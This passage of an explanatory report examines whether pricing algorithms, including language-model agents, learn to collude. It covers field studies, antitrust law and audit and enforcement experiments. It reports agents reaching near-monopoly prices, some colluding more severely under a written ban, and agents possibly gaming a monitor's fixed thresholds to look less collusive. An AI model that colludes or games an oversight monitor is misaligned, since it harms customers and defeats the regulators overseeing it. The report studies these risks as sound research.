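Since 2s(1 − s) is never more than one half, this average is at most the midpoint between cost and the monopoly price. The monopoly theorem requires sellers to plan for their rivals' next revision, but sellers in this model choose the rule that does best against the current mix of rules.

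Having more sellers causes a further problem, because two that undercut keep reacting to each other and ignore a third that resets its price. Cycles were also rare in the data. Musolff's figures imply that a product had at least one cycling offer about 2 per cent of the time, although the detection method misses many cycles because it requires at least four in a row with seven steps each.

Fisher (2025), in an article from the American Antitrust Institute, argues that when real pricing algorithms lower prices, the cuts are short-lived and higher prices follow. Musolff's results support this for products where a seller resets, but not for online retail as a whole. Suppliers of repricers have a reason to spread the practice. The Sling, an opinion site on competition policy, quotes some that promise to "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7".

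### Higher markups without rivals

Adams and colleagues also compared American firms that had advertised AI pricing jobs with firms that had not. Between 2010 and 2023, the adopters' markups, sales and employment grew faster. The adopters were already larger and more productive in 2010, so their success may have led them to adopt AI pricing rather than resulted from it.

Even a causal effect on markups would not show collusion. The paper explains its findings with a model of a monopolist that doesn't know its demand and has no rival to collude with. In the model, AI helps the firm learn what different customers will pay, which brings its prices closer to the most profitable ones and raises its average markup.

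The job advertisements also miss firms that buy pricing software from a supplier. An Amazon seller that subscribes to a repricer, or a petrol station that uses its brand's software, would not count as an adopter unless its company also advertised for AI pricing staff. The results are therefore of little use for understanding the markets in the other two studies.

### When software lowers prices

Better forecasts of demand can make collusion harder. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, cited by Assad and colleagues, found that better prediction could allow collusion in some markets but tempt sellers to undercut in others. In the logit duopoly, the best cut from the monopoly price gains 0.075, while a period of punishment costs 0.108 in present value. If a seller knows that today's demand is twice the usual level, the cut gains 0.150 and one period of punishment no longer deters it. Two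 periods would deter it, so patient sellers could still collude by threatening a longer punishment. Software can also correct prices that are too high to maximize the seller's profit. Among German stations without a local competitor, adopting the software lowered the highest prices by 1.2 cents per litre.

Advertising can reverse the usual result. Zhao and Berman simulated Q-learning agents that set both a price and a bid for the advertising slot at the top of a page of search results. When searching takes a lot of effort, shoppers look at little beyond that slot, so competing sellers bid heavily for it and pass the cost on to customers. In this case, the agents learned to keep their bids low, which reduced their costs so much that prices fell below the competitive level. When shoppers compared many products, prices ended up above that level.

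Zhao and Berman then examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Their estimates suggest that about a third of sellers use pricing algorithms, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. As the simulations predict, heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices where search costs were high. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred algorithm use from sellers' prices moving together, which shared cost changes could also explain. But in the simulation, the agents colluded on their advertising bids and customers happened to benefit, so a price below the competitive level doesn't rule out collusion.

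The platform's choice of which products to show shoppers also affects prices. Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* describes simulations by Xingchen Xu, Stephanie Lee and Yong Tan, who used Expedia hotel-booking data to model shoppers realistically. When the platform recommended products to maximise its revenue, it kept expensive ones visible, and the sellers' algorithms learned to charge more. When it maximised shoppers' satisfaction, it hid expensive products and prices fell. Showing more products could then leave shoppers worse off, because a seller with a high price was less likely to be hidden.

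### The six premises outside the laboratory

The two field settings meet different parts of the monopoly theorem:

| Premise | Amazon repricers | German petrol stations |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar sellers | Identical products, but often more than two sellers | Similar fuel and many two-station markets |
| Almost instant reactions | Usually | Often not: an average of 54 minutes after response times changed |
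| Rules stay fixed between revisions | Yes, until the owner changes the settings | No, if the software keeps learning |
| A reviser can work out its rival's rule | Plausible, because the menus are short | Unlikely |
| Revisers look ahead and optimise exactly | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Revisers respond only to the rival's current rule | Unknown | Unknown |

Amazon's simple repricers thus fit the theorem more closely than more sophisticated software does. They differ from it mainly in the number of sellers and the owners' foresight. Many owners chose undercutting, and market prices fell for two months afterwards. These owners may not have been short-sighted, since undercutting can be the best choice against rivals that rarely change their prices. But in the theorem, the climb to the monopoly price starts with a switch to tit-for-tat, not to undercutting.

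### Identifying collusion by learned agents

Neither study establishes that self-taught software has learned to collude in a real market. The sellers Musolff studied chose rules that people had written, and the German researchers could not observe the software. To settle the question, a researcher would need to know which program each seller used, when it was learning, and when its owner or supplier changed it. A rise in prices while the program was learning and nobody was altering its settings would be much better evidence than a delay between adoption and a price rise.

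The researcher would also need data on sales and costs to calculate whether undercutting would have been profitable with and without the rivals' response. Ordinary price changes are poor evidence of that response, because a fall in wholesale costs or local demand can lead two stations to cut their prices within minutes of each other.

Changes in a seller's pricing that have nothing to do with the market would solve this problem. A seller could agree to change its price at random times, or a technical fault might freeze one seller's price while its rival's software kept running. Either would serve the same purpose as the forced price changes in the simulations.

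Comparing pairs of sellers that share a software supplier with pairs that don't would help separate independent learning from the effects of common software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software petrol stations use. Such a census would make this comparison possible in Germany, where the price data already exist.

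## What the law, audits and design changes can reach

Even if the German researchers had shown that two stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts, that alone would not have been enough to sue under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not forbid high prices, so a plaintiff has to establish an agreement.

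*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit on hotel prices in Atlantic City, explains how plaintiffs can prove an agreement without direct evidence. Parallel prices are not enough, because each seller may have chosen its price independently. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a seller's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two often show only that the sellers watch each other. A plaintiff's case then tends to depend on evidence of contact between the sellers, and two pricing agents that see only each other's prices leave no such evidence.

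According to *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, an algorithm that merely monitors and reacts to rivals is hard to sue over without an actual agreement. This is true even if the owners expect prices to rise. The same applies to the sellers in the monopoly theorem. One adopts tit-for-tat because it expects the other to raise its price, but neither promises anything.

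### Harrington's argument and tacit agreement

American courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds". Two managers who separately adopt learning programs without foreseeing collusion have not made such an agreement, and the programs cannot make one because they have no minds in the legal sense. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington therefore concluded that high prices reached this way are lawful, even when rewards and punishments sustain them.

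Harrington proposed banning certain pricing rules instead. Courts look for messages partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but they could observe a program's by feeding it a rival's price cut and recording its response, much as experimenters do with trained agents. Deciding which responses to ban is difficult because lowering a price after a rival does so is also ordinary competition. A program that keeps learning may also have changed by the time an expert tests it.

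Others would extend the idea of agreement. Richard Posner, then a law professor, argued in 1969 that a price rise can be an offer that rivals accept by matching it. On this view, the switch to tit-for-tat in the monopoly theorem could be an offer. Donald Turner, another antitrust scholar, had objected in 1962 that no court could sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices. Software weakens this objection, because a court could order a firm to remove a specific rule from its program. But by 2015 Posner, now an appeals judge, was writing that tacit collusion does not violate antitrust law. The offer-and-acceptance theory also doesn't fit Hansen and colleagues' sellers, who reached high prices without using any information about each other.

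### Sellers who share a pricing service

Two recent appeals cases concern a different situation, in which competing hotels bought pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court held that separate decisions to buy the same advice do not restrain competition, and that even "consciously parallel conduct" does not violate Section 1. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

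The Atlantic City guests went further, alleging that each hotel continuously supplied private data on prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors did the same, and received recommendations based on the combined data. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 per cent of these recommendations, and only selected staff could override them. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by 22 per cent. The Third Circuit found this surprising for casinos, which have an extra reason to fill their rooms with potential gamblers.

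In July 2026 the court became the first federal appeals court to allow algorithmic price-fixing claims to proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests still have to prove their allegations. The ruling also keeps the agreement requirement, so it does not help against independent agents.

When two sellers use the same language model, the arrangement is closer to the Las Vegas case if each seller's agent sees only public prices and its own results. It is closer to the Atlantic City case if the developer retrains the model on both sellers' private results, as in a version of Cao and Hu's model. But the sellers might not know about the retraining, and the Atlantic City complaint relied heavily on what each hotel knew.

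### What the state laws add

The California Legislature's *AB 325* took effect on 1 January 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes its definition of a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. This seems broad enough to include a language model that two sellers use separately to respond to each other's public prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* notes that the law does not define "coerces".

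The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not rule out independent action. Firms using their own proprietary tools are unaffected, according to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

The New York and Connecticut laws focus on housing. New York prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including through software that coordinates their decisions, according to PYMNTS. Connecticut bans certain rent-setting software, with penalties of up to $1 million for a company, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026). Neither law is a general ban on high prices that algorithms learn to set independently.

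### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Since 1972, the Court of Justice has applied this term to firms that knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without an agreement. But the court also allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In a 1993 case on wood pulp, it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Two agents that learn separately from public prices therefore probably fall outside Article 101.

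A shared service can fall within the EU ban on concerted practices more easily. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it.

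| Situation | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | New state laws | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree to fix prices through software | Illegal | Illegal where the law applies | Illegal |
| Sellers knowingly pool private data in one service and follow its prices | A court may infer an agreement | California makes suing easier, and some states restrict rent software | Probably illegal |
| Sellers separately buy the same software, which does not pool their data | Lawful by itself | In California, illegal only with an agreement or coercion | Probably lawful without contact or a common understanding |
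| Independent agents learn to charge high prices | Lawful | Generally not covered | Probably lawful |

Some European authorities can also act without proving an infringement. Britain's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes. Germany gave its Federal Cartel Office a similar power in 2023, for markets where an inquiry finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition. These powers could in principle cover independent agents, because the authority does not need to find an agreement.

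### The case against new rules

*Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that existing law is adequate. For shared services, it cites the settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage may now use private data only if the data is at least a year old and aggregated over a wide area. The article contrasts this with the Las Vegas case, where it says the software did not collect private data. According to the Ninth Circuit, however, the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels did supply private data, but not that Cendyn pooled it.

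Gardner and Londoño argue that experiments with independent pricing agents produce collusion only under special conditions, especially when there are few sellers and no new ones can enter. They also say that cheap pricing software helps small firms compete, and that governments should remove barriers to entry instead of regulating algorithms.

The number of sellers matters, but four identical language-model agents still came close to the monopoly price in Lee's experiment. Some real markets have few sellers, such as Germany's two-station petrol markets. The RealPage settlement worked by restricting shared data, so it is not evidence that existing law can deal with agents that share no data.

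MacKay and Weinstein favour regulating when and how firms set prices, but a broad new rule could still do harm or fail. One possible rule would forbid programs from reacting to rivals' prices. This would remove tit-for-tat, the central mechanism of the monopoly theorem, but it would also stop programs from matching price cuts. It would not guarantee competition either, because sellers who could choose only fixed prices, and revised them in turn, would be playing something close to Maskin and Tirole's alternating game, where patient sellers still earn at least about half of the monopoly profit.

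### Auditing for regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose that an auditor use a seller's data to estimate its *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. This is the extra profit the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A seller passes the test, which does not depend on messages or threats, if its average regret is close to zero.

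If both sellers in the logit duopoly charge 1.93, each misses a gain of 0.075 per period by not undercutting. This regret is 22 per cent of its profit, so each seller fails the test. If both charge 1.47, neither has any regret and both pass. The test catches sellers that don't undercut because they are trying to avoid retaliation and sellers that have not learned that undercutting pays, so it does not require deciding whether the collusion is genuine or spurious.

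The auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. In the original version, the program must have some chance of charging every price, and must record the probabilities. If it charges 1.66 in 2 per cent of periods, the auditor can give each of those observations 50 times the usual weight to estimate what charging 1.66 throughout would have earned. A 2025 follow-up by Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang drops the requirement to try every price and uses the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller cannot pass just by leaving gaps in its records.

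A bigger problem is that a seller could pass the audit by exaggerating its costs, as the follow-up acknowledges, unless the authority can establish which costs are reasonable. For example, a seller that charges 1.93 against a rival at 1.93 would have no regret if its unit cost were 1.53 instead of 1.

A seller passes the audit if it responded well to its rivals' actual prices, even if those prices were not competitive. Hartline and co-authors support the audit by arguing that prices should be competitive if all the sellers pass, so auditing only one is risky.

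The no-threats result shows why. A learner with no swap regret passes the audit, even though prices in its market are far above the competitive level. Its rival, the optimiser, fails badly because it could have earned nearly 1 per period instead of 0.37 by always undercutting the learner slightly, if the learner's prices had stayed the same, as the audit assumes. But the learner would soon have lowered its price, so the optimiser gave up almost nothing in the long run.

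An authority that penalised the optimiser would in effect be punishing it for pricing too high. If it instead excused sellers whose rivals would have responded to a price cut, it would also have to excuse sellers that use a grim trigger, since they can offer the same defence. The audit conflicts with the theorem's fifth premise, that sellers look ahead, because a seller must price as if its rivals would not react in order to pass.

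### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Experimenters have also tried to prevent high prices directly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three interventions:

- **A warning.** The prompt told the agents that someone was monitoring the market.
- **Expected damages.** The simulation reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level. The deduction was the probability of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges. The agents saw their reduced profit but were not told the formula.
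- **A third seller.** In each period, this seller charged a random price centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

Each version had seven runs per prompt. The index here is based on prices, and the results are for the last 50 of 300 periods:

| Intervention | Price, cautious prompt | Index, cautious prompt | Index, aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
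| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning changed only the agents' instructions, and six of the seven cautious-prompt runs still ended above the competitive price. Damages reduced the profit from high prices. They worked even though the agents' notes showed no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator, and by the end the deduction averaged only about 5 per cent of profit. The design draws on an earlier model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price but fixed fines do not affect it. However, Garra's simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, whereas a real one would have to estimate it.

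The third seller removes the theorem's first premise, that there are only two sellers, and its random prices make it harder for the agents to coordinate. Some of the fall in prices comes from ordinary competition, since the competitive price with this seller present is about 1.38. The intervention pushed the agents' prices below even that, too low for them to maximise their own profits. These results come from one model and seven runs per version, so they are only a first indication of which approach works best.

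### A written ban and outside enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban with enforcement in a larger experiment. Two language-model agents chose how much to produce of two products. They could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The experiment used six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs for each of three conditions.

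In the first condition, nobody restrained the agents. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored output for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspended the seller. Agents received a notice of their status every round and could regain good standing.

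| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Outside enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The ban had little effect on collusion overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more severely under it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. It works by ordinary deterrence, since colluding is unprofitable when the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds the extra profit. The threat alone was not enough, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or other sanction, and the program imposed 427 fines.

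The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The program monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion, so agents could score as less collusive by avoiding those patterns while still restricting output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The sellers' total profit fell by 16 per cent, but part of that fall came from fines, which do not lower prices for customers.

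Instructions have had very uneven effects across experiments. The ban barely worked here, and Garra's warning had a moderate effect, but a similar instruction brought the prices of Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents down almost to cost. An instruction is easy to add, but an authority could not assume it works without testing the particular model and prompt.

### Training an agent's preferences

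Changing the model itself might be more reliable than changing its prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o extra training on simple economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned a moral preference based on Immanuel Kant's idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. The researchers then placed pairs of identical agents in the logit duopoly, with three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt:

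| Agent | Price, cautious prompt | Price, aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices and made them less sensitive to the prompt. This approach targets the agent's objective, which the theorem assumes is profit.

It is unclear why the moral agent charged the least. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival acted the same way has a reason to raise its price, because both sellers earn the most when they both charge 1.93. If sellers give this hypothetical profit a weight of 40 per cent, roughly what Lu and colleagues estimated for the moral agent, and give current profit the rest, the equilibrium price is about 1.66, compared with 1.47 for purely self-interested sellers. The training may have taught the agent a more general restraint that happened to help customers,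 but three runs are too few to show that it would help them in other markets.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make undercutting more attractive without changing the sellers' software. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulated Q-learning agents. The simpler rule they studied shows customers only the cheapest offers.

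Suppose a platform shows only one of the two sellers in the logit duopoly. The sellers' best joint price is then about 1.80, at which the displayed seller earns 0.55. If they share the display equally, each averages 0.28, so a small price cut nearly doubles a seller's profit for one period. But patient sellers can still collude. If a cut leads to permanent competition for the display, with prices at cost, a grim trigger keeps the price up if the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 without the display rule.

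Johnson and co-authors' stronger rule continues to reward a price cut in later periods. A seller that wins the display by cutting its price keeps an advantage as long as its price stays low, so its rival cannot easily win customers back by retaliating. The seller can expect to earn close to 0.55 for many periods instead of 0.28, which makes the cut more attractive to a patient seller. This weakens punishment, which sustains both ordinary tacit collusion and tit-for-tat. In the simulations, the rule also made it harder for the Q-learning agents to take turns winning customers, which they could do under simpler rules.

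The stronger rule treats sellers differently even when they charge the same price, and it may hide products that some customers would prefer. It also works only if the platform is willing to use it. Johnson and co-authors found that a platform can gain from lower prices, but the revenue-maximising platform in the Expedia simulations raised prices.
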